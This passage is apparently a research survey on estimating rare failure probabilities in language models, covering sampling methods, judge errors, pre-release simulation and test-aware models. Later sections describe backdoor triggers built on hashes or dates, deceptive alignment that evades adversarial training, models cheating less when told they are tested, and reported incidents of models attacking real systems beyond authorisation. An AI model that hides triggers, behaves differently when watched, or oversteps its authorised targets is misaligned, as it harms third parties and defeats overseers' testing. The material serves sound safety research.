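The fitted adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a tester normally doesn't have. It can also hide large errors. If every estimate is exactly 100 times too high, setting a to 0.01 gives a perfect score. The adjusted loss therefore measures how well a method distinguishes rare tokens from rarer ones, but not whether its estimates are accurate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark with a rule that doesn't need the adjustment. Their rule is

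loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt,

where the integral runs over all values t between the estimate and the true probability p. It adds up the distance from the truth along the way, and gives more weight to values closer to zero. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same whether p is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

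The user chooses α to say how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The table ignores the tiny effect of ε.

| α | Loss if 10 times too high | Loss if 10 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

Parulekar and Liu recommend 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. An optional further weight makes errors on the rarest events count more.

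Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the public code for QLD that had made its results worse. With the corrected code and no fitted adjustment, QLD had a lower average loss than both versions of importance sampling on all three models, the reverse of the original ranking. They don't separate the effects of the two changes. The frequent zeros are probably an important cause of the reversal, since the adjustment no longer corrects for them.

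### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations of the last layer. Multilevel splitting moves samples towards failure in stages, and for images it does this by changing the pixels slightly. Text can't be changed that slightly, because a token can only be replaced by another token. They used activations because these can change by any amount.

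Their program first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to the activations. It then applies splitting to 2,000 sets of activations, scoring each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. Each stage keeps the top 40%, copies them, and makes 900 random moves per copy, with an acceptance rule that keeps the copies consistent with the fitted distribution. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

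The table shows the average losses with α = 1.5, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting in activation space | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Splitting is clearly best on the one-layer and four-layer models and practically tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Its advantage is largest for the rarest targets. For those that turned up 5 to 19 times in the 4.3 billion runs, its loss was about 18 on every model, while QLD's was between 95 and 139. Splitting also did better on all three models for targets that turned up 50 to 199 times, so noise in the measured values does not fully explain its advantage on the rarest ones. For targets that turned up at least 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two larger models.

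However, all these losses are high. The true probabilities range from one in a billion to one in 100,000, so answering "one in 10 million" for every token would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. An error of that size gives a loss of 16.2 under this rule, which is below splitting's average on all three models. The constant answer would average only about 5. Always answering zero would average roughly 600, which is lower than the independent-token method's average on the four-layer model.

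The comparison is slightly unfair, because the constant answer relies on knowing the range of the true values, and a few very bad estimates can dominate an average. But it shows that a single estimate isn't yet reliable enough to take at face value. Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the problem, because five runs of splitting on the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, while the errors differed between tokens by factors of five to more than a thousand.

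### Where splitting goes wrong

The splitting method estimates how often the target appears under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution of real activations. Parulekar and Liu examined this on the two-layer model, using 12 targets for hexadecimal inputs. When they fitted a bell curve to each coordinate, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Only one estimate was that far too low with the distribution they normally use, which makes extreme values more common, and none were with a version in which extreme values also tend to occur together.

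These differences come entirely from assumptions about activations more extreme than almost any in the sample. Ordinary samples aren't enough to determine which assumption is right, and the best choice for hexadecimal inputs may not be the best for other text. Splitting and QLD's synthetic combinations can also both produce activations that no actual text would.

Splitting also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, an estimate took about 400 seconds, compared with 132 for importance sampling with a Markov chain, 72 for the independent-token version and just over one for QLD. Splitting used about 40 times as many arithmetic operations as the Markov chain version. With that much computation, direct sampling could run the model several million times, enough to measure a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 15%. Splitting is therefore worth the extra computation only for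 the rarer targets in the benchmark.

### When it is better to guess too high

The ranking changes again if underestimates cost more. With α = 2, the average losses are:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting in activation space | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

QLD wins because its estimates are usually too high. On most kinds of input, its loss was around 5, the same as if every estimate were about 400 times too high.

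Whether that is acceptable depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a developer releases a model only if its estimated failure probability is below one in a million. If the true probability is one in 100,000, an estimate 100 times too low leads the developer to release a model that fails the standard. If the true probability is one in 100 million, an estimate 400 times too high leads the developer to hold back a model that meets it. The unnecessary delay is the smaller mistake when the failure would be catastrophic, but when it would be minor, so many false alarms would make the test useless.

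QLD tends to overestimate, but some of its estimates are far too low, so its results are not upper bounds. Its average loss on the two-layer model is 2,017, and overestimates can't explain a loss that large. With α = 2, even an estimate a billion times too high gives a loss of only about 20. A cautious tester could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a chosen safety factor, which makes the margin explicit. But a factor of 100 is not enough when the estimate is 1,000 times too low.

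### From single tokens to real failures

A developer could block a single dangerous token with a filter, but the failures that matter usually involve long answers or a series of actions, so their probability depends on many tokens. The Alignment Research Center suggests that another language model could judge whether a failure has occurred. For example, the first model could be counted as writing buggy code if a second model answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The second model's mistakes would then affect the estimate.

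Real prompts are not strings of independent tokens either. A separate language model could generate more natural inputs, and QLD would work on them without changes. Importance sampling would need new ways to choose G and draw samples from it. Splitting would need a new fit to the activations, and nobody has tested whether the same kind of distribution would suit a large model.

A tester could also replace the fitted adjustment with one based on more common failures, but for QLD it would probably be too small for rare tokens, because QLD's overestimates grow as the targets become rarer. The adjustment could use the tokens on which Parulekar and Liu chose the settings of their splitting method. Those tokens have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which direct sampling can measure, so they could show whether a method's estimates are usually too high or too low. They provide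 little information about what to do with an estimate of zero.

Researchers have since begun to estimate the chances of rare events in whole responses, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw responses from the original model and periodically shift more of the computation to unfinished ones that seem likely, based on the model's internal activations, to end in the failure. Because every continuation comes from the original model, the method needs neither a fitted distribution of activations nor a separate model that fails more often.

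## Safety-trained chat models: harmful answers at the scale of deployment

The small models in Wu and Hilton's benchmark always output the token with the highest logit, so the prompt was the only source of randomness. A chat model usually samples each token from the probabilities it computes. A company estimating how often its model will give a harmful answer therefore has to account for both the questions people ask and the randomness in the model's answers.

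### Which question, and which answer

Let q(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to question x. The overall failure probability is the average of q over the questions that users ask:

p = average of q(x) over x drawn from D.

Two models with the same p can pose different risks. Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000 and never to any other, while a second model gives a harmful answer to every question one time in 1,000. A tester who asks each question once will find about the same number of failures in both. But someone who asks the second model the same question 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, whatever the question is. Repeating a question to the first model doesn't change whether the answer is harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a refusal shows only that one answer was safe.

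Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a request affects the chance of a harmful answer. They gave five small, open, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, phrased as plain questions with no tricks to get around the training. A separate model judged the answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer when the model answered once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

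| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of affected requests rises from about 5 to about 232. A request counts as affected if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so this doesn't mean that the model usually complies. The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request.

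### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Most of those 10,000 answers are refusals, so direct sampling is wasteful. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that refuses less often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model.

These weights vary widely because each is a product with one factor per token. If the original model is 5% less likely than the altered one to choose each of 100 tokens, the weight is 0.95^100, or about 1 in 170. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 1 in 38,000. The few answers with the largest weights can then dominate the estimate, so Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to choose an altered version that fails often but stays close to the original.

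The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make things up. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

For most requests, 1,000 draws gave about the same result as counting failures in 10,000 direct samples, but some estimates were off. The comparison also leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it gives little evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Yet the method often returns estimates that low. For one request, it gave 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Zero can't be right, because a model that can pick any token gives every possible answer some probability. Importance sampling tends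 to underestimate when it has too few draws, so a tester should take these figures to mean only that the method didn't find the failure.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but blend it with the original in different proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a request and extend the trend to the original. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the original's share rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, the estimate for the original is 0.01%. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling.

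However, they scored the methods by how well each one separated requests with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from requests with none. A method could score perfectly even if all its estimates were 100 times too low. Their version of importance sampling also draws directly from the less safe model, without first searching for a closer one, a step Angell and colleagues found important. Nobody knows whether the straight-line trend holds for other models or for much rarer failures.

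### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings generally kept the meaning and weren't intended to make harmful answers more likely, but they often changed the probability of one by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording.

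The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so Angell and colleagues checked by directly sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests. The most effective rewording raised the share of requests that led to a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

An accurate value of q for one wording therefore provides little information about the risk from a topic. If 25 people each word their question differently, one wording may produce nearly all of the harmful answers.

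### Forecasting the worst of many questions

A developer may have 1,000 test questions for a model that will receive billions of real ones, some of them worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for predicting how bad the worst will be, as measured by q. Let Q(n) be the value of q that one question in n exceeds. In 100,000 questions, the highest q should be around Q(100,000).

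Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and assume that the scores follow the shape called Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of questions above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of Q, the line means that

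−log Q(n) = C/n^d,

where C and d are constants from the fit.

Suppose one test question in 100 has a q above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a q above 10^−4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4 with a tenfold increase in n, so it should keep halving:

| One question in | has a q above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
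| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

A test with one answer per question would probably have found no failures, but a deployment with a million questions would probably include at least one question that produces a harmful answer about a third of the time it is asked. The forecast is sensitive to luck in the test. If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 10.

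Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 questions were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 50, which suggests that some forecasts were off by a factor of thousands. For a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, the average error corresponds to a factor of 250. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and this happened with 34% of the method's forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

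In these tests, q was usually the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This number can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling, but it excludes every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per question and searched them for a keyword. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but samples this small can measure only fairly high probabilities.

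Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their estimate of the probability of any answer that the judge considers harmful. They also dropped the extrapolation. If F is the share of test questions with a q of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds t is

1 − F^n.

If one test question in 1,000 exceeds t, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions will exceed it is 63%. The formula matched the results well in a test that used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But the test was fairly easy, because the rewordings were split at random and nearly every request in the second group also had a rewording in the first. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst test question, and predicting that was the purpose of the original forecast. The obvious next step, as Angell and colleagues suggest, is to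 combine the better estimates of q with the extrapolation.

Both methods assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to the model, and that people may start using it for new purposes.

### When the judge fails more often than the model

All these estimates depend on a judge. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in 100,000, and the judge recognises every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Among a million answers, the judge flags all 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is about 0.101%, about 100 times the true rate, and only about one flagged answer in 100 is harmful. If a new version of the model halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only from 0.1010% to 0.1005%.

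In general, the two rates are related by

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p),

where s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is its false alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this relation to correct a measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses it to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. Both estimate the judge's error rates from a smaller set of answers whose correct labels are known.

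The correction works well for common failures. But in the example above, estimating p to within 10% requires knowing the false alarm rate to within one in a million, which would take about a billion correctly labeled harmless answers. It is much easier for people to read the 1,010 flagged answers and count the harmful ones.

Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal what the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines missed failures in agents that handle transactions, and argues that the reported quality should be corrected using the judge's measured miss rate. If a judge catches only one harmful answer in five, the reviewers in the example will find two and miss the other eight, which are among nearly a million unflagged answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from the judge. But if people labeled a few thousand ordinary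 answers, they would probably find no failures this rare, so their labels would provide no information about how many the judge misses.

False alarms could also explain part of the rise after 10,000 answers. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged answers to 17.9% of the requests, so its false alarm rate on that model was at most about 2 in 100,000, assuming false alarms were equally likely on every request. The judge might still make more mistakes on the other models' answers, for example if their refusals contain more information. Some of the flagged answers are clearly harmful, including one in which Llama-3.1-8B warns that fake passports are illegal and then gives general steps for making one.

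Measured failure rates also depend on the definition of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 9,000 answers each under several definitions of failure. The ratios between their failure rates change with the definition, because the broader definitions also count gibberish or any answer that isn't a refusal.

### Provable bounds for one question

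Because a model calculates the probability of each token before choosing one, its possible answers form a tree of branches with known probabilities. If it starts with "Sure" 1% of the time and then names a forbidden substance in 2% of those cases, the probability of a harmful answer, q, is at least 1 in 5,000. Each additional harmful branch found raises this lower bound, and each branch found to contain only harmless answers lowers the upper bound. These bounds hold regardless of how the branches were chosen.

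Nazeri and colleagues use the model's activations to find branches that are likely to be harmful. For a question to Llama-3.2-3B about making a bomb, they needed to generate only about 1,000 tokens to prove that q is at least 6 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures and gave an upper bound of about 5% at 95% confidence, which is about 80,000 times the lower bound. When the model was set to favor its most likely tokens more strongly, the proven lower bound fell to about 4 in 10^19.

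The judge here was a list of three chemical names, so even a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful. A lower bound on the failure rate, even a proven one, cannot show that a model is safe.

That takes an upper bound. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that calculates both bounds for a written rule about the output, and proves that they are valid whenever the program stops. But to prove that q is below one in a million, the program must show that harmless answers account for at least 99.9999% of the probability. This is very hard when answers are long, because the probability is spread over so many of them. Even a 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 95% would account for only about 1 in 29,000 of the total. The program also can't stop at the first words of a refusal, since the model may refuse and then comply, as in the passport example. Tight upper bounds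 therefore seem feasible mainly for short outputs, and each bound would cover only one question.

### Predicted and observed rates

OpenAI has compared its predictions of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier model, remove that model's last answer and have the new model write another. This gives a realistic mix of questions, and models are less likely to recognise the conversations as tests. An automated judge counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, and in real conversations after release.

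The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers, along with the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
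| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused problems in the past, was right in 7 of the 13.

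The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the way tools respond. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

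Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in the cases a developer most needs to know about, where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its prediction was closer in 8 of those 11 cases. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions before release and revised them after it, but before looking at the results. They later corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse.

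The same judge produced the predicted and observed rates, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. If the judge misses half of the harassing answers, both figures will be half the true rate. The observed rates at least limit how often the judge raises false alarms. For extremism, it flagged 4.6 answers in 100,000, so its false alarm rate there can't be much higher than that.

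OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. With a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such rare failures. The simulation also cannot reveal failures that occur only when people use a new model in ways they didn't use the old one.

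Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. For recent models, the predictions were within a factor of about three on average. For misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool use or about having completed the work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. The public conversations contain few such tasks, though people increasingly use AI for them.

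## A model that behaves differently when it is tested

A failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the inputs are similar. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in real use, and it can change a failure rate enormously. Suppose a model fails on every input of one kind and on no others. If one test input in a billion is of that kind, the measured failure rate is one in a billion. If one input in a hundred is of that kind in real use, the same model fails ten million times as often.

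Testing a model that can recognise tests is harder than testing a driverless car in a new city. Engineers can go to the city and drive the car there, but every input that testers produce for the model may carry signs that it comes from a test.

### An assistant that passes every test

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a thought experiment in which a powerful AI assistant for engineers receives a project description and suggests an action. Its makers want it never to suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never happen in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would be catastrophic, but a driverless car hitting a pedestrian would not.

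The makers also have a catastrophe detector, which flags any action that would cause such harm. They can use it during training, but running it on every suggestion afterwards would cost too much. In an emergency, blocking a suggestion could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

The usual precaution is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that set off the detector and the developers train the assistant until those inputs no longer do. ARC gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Ordinary users may come across inputs that the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than the red team did. The assistant may also be deceptively aligned, meaning it has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it detects signs of training.

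### Triggers that testers cannot produce

Hilton gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. Until 2032 it behaves exactly as its makers want, and then it does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles to 2032, but a capable model would probably notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

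Some triggers are easy to recognise but practically impossible to compute in advance. ARC mentions a cryptographic puzzle that somebody may solve one day. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover sufficiently large primes from their product in a reasonable time. A model could store such a product and start to misbehave when an input contains the two primes, perhaps in a news report about the solution. Testers would have to solve the puzzle themselves to produce that input in advance.

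Hilton's other example uses a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of bits. Computing the hash of an input is quick. But if the function is well designed, the only known way to find an input with a particular hash is to try one input after another. Suppose a model fails whenever the hash of its input starts with 100 zeros. A computer that tried a trillion inputs per second would need about 40 billion years to find one. Yet the failure probability is easy to estimate. Each bit is zero for about half of all inputs, and nobody knows of any relation between the bits, so for random inputs

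p ≈ (1/2)^100 ≈ 8 × 10^−31.

Methods that have to find a failing input would all return zero here. Direct sampling would never hit one. Importance sampling has to favour inputs that are more likely to fail, but nothing about an input indicates what its hash will be. Multilevel splitting needs a score that rises gradually towards failure, and the number of leading zeros in the hash doesn't work because the smallest change to the input scrambles the whole hash. An input whose hash has 50 leading zeros is no better a starting point than any other.

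Suppose the makers have two copies of the engineering assistant, and one contains an extra branch with such a trigger. The copies give the same output on every input anyone can produce, so testing cannot tell them apart. Someone who examined the weights might still see the branch.

A model can contain a dangerous branch that testers can't trigger. An attacker could choose a secret phrase and store only its 256-bit hash in the model, so that the branch runs only when an input's hash matches. For random inputs, the failure probability would be about 10^−77. In use, the failure rate would depend entirely on how often the attacker types the phrase.

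### Spreading the input distribution

ARC proposes that testers describe a distribution that includes failing inputs, so they don't have to find a specific one. A red team's method of producing inputs already defines such a distribution. Even if the team would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, an algorithm might be able to estimate that probability from the model's internals. Activation extrapolation is a simple form of this approach.

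For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't know. Suppose the model checks three details, and a random guess gets each one right one time in 10,000. All three are right in one input in a trillion, so testers would need about 3 trillion runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But the network may contain three units that each respond to one detail. An algorithm could recognise from the weights that the model fails when all three are on, measure how often each unit is on, and multiply the three frequencies. Measuring the frequencies with an error of 10% takes about a million runs. The makers could use the result to choose a model without this behaviour or to train the behaviour away.

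A simple inequality shows what such an estimate implies for real use. Let G be the wide distribution and D the unknown distribution in use. Suppose G gives every input at least δ times the probability that D gives it. Each failing input then contributes at least δ times as much to the failure probability under G as under D, so

p under D ≤ (p under G) / δ.

In the 2032 example, δ is one in a trillion if the test inputs are realistic apart from the three details. To show that the failure rate in 2032 will be below one in a million, the makers would have to show that the failure probability under G is below 10^−18. This is why ARC cares about probabilities that would otherwise be too small to matter.

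A wider distribution leaves out fewer inputs but makes δ smaller. ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs. In the extreme, this makes all possible texts equally likely, so the distribution includes every catastrophic input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10^−4,699, and almost all the texts are gibberish. ARC accepts that the failures found this way might be highly unrealistic, though it thinks making them rarer could still help.

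Testers may be able to describe inputs that they can't produce. Hilton suggests asking about the distribution of inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. Nobody can draw a sample from it, but an algorithm that uses the model's weights might work out what the model does on such inputs. On this distribution, the failure probability of the model with the hash trigger would be 1 instead of 8 × 10^−31.

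### Signs that models recognise tests

Current models show signs of recognising tests. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one of the main findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models behaved about equally well on most alignment tests.

Two models can get the same test score even if the newer one misbehaves more often when it doesn't recognise a test. In an invented example, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all runs. If the model recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 2% of the runs it doesn't recognise. If a newer model also scores 1% but recognises three quarters of the tests, it misbehaves in 4% of the runs it doesn't recognise. OpenAI's finding is a reason to trust the test scores less, but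 it doesn't show that the failure rate in use is higher than the measured one, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

Researchers detect much of a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning, so they may miss some of it. OpenAI warns that reasoning about grading and oversight, which it calls metagaming, may not remain visible in what the model writes.

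A more direct method is to run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a comparison, using a task that offers Anthropic's models a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. A test this obvious would therefore have shown about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 did without the hint. The 34% may also differ from the rate in real use, since the model may have suspected a test even without the hint. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

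Different tests of the same model can also give very different rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A critic objected that in at least half of the runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned how it would be graded. Later that month, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that in other simulated exercises, the same model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate.

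The results of 0% and 29.2% don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different input distributions. Neither is a failure rate for ordinary use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and a language model simulated everything the tested model interacted with. Even a thousand runs of OpenAI's test without a failure would show only that the rate is below 0.3% for tasks like those in the test. OpenAI has since added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

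### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models made the opposite mistake. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence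 was unambiguous. Its statements about being in a simulation are therefore a poor guide to how it would have behaved if it had believed it wasn't in one.

The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

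Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found no others as serious. It also built a replica of the exercise. The results imply very different rates, depending on which runs one counts:

| Runs counted | Share with a serious failure |
|---|---|
| All 481 million records searched | 7 runs, or 1 in 69 million |
| 141,000 security exercises in the first search, with suspected internet access | 6 runs, or 1 in 23,500 |
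| Replica of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| Replica of the exercise, two newer models | about 30% |

The first figure is low mainly because most of the records come from situations where such an attack could hardly happen. The replica is close to the situation that caused the trouble, but it is a simulation. The newer models attacked only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might attack less often in the real world. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real use for the same reason.

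Anthropic found no attempts to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents don't show that the models hide bad behaviour from testers. But its tests before release hadn't revealed that failures this serious could happen, partly because none of them gave a model both mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic considers it an open problem to build tests that represent a model's behaviour in use.

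### What would the estimate mean?

A listener at a talk by Hilton asked why the probability of a catastrophe under an ordinary distribution should represent the risk under an adversarial one. Hilton replied that all adversarial training has this problem, because testers always have to come up with plausible situations, but wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

ARC's better reply is that the estimate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a model to produce by accident. In one of its examples, the detector flags an action only if 20 measurements are too high at once. If each is too high on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the probability that a model sets off the detector by accident is 10^−40. A deceptively aligned model might mistake a test for real use, and attempt a catastrophic action, once in a trillion tests.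 An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million would still distinguish this model from one that could set off the detector only by accident. The makers could then reject the deceptive model, but they still wouldn't know how often it would cause a catastrophe in use.

Some estimates can't be checked. Suppose a model has N possible inputs and is equally likely to fail on none of them or on exactly one, but it is too hard to work out which. ARC considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of the failure probability. This estimate reflects what the testers know, but it is certain to be wrong for the actual model, whose true failure probability is either 0 or 1/N.

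ARC also concedes that wide distributions won't catch every deceptively aligned model. Such a model may predict a particular input that the testers don't know about or can't produce. ARC hopes to include the model's own predictions of its future inputs in the estimate, but has no working method yet. When a critic called the overall plan unlikely to succeed, the plan's author agreed that some of it probably wouldn't work out as hoped, and was open to filling some of the gaps by experiment.

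### Can a model fool the detector?

ARC doesn't know how to build a reliable catastrophe detector either. Its default approach is to use a weaker AI system that people trust. This system would get more time than the assistant, question the assistant about each part of its plan, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

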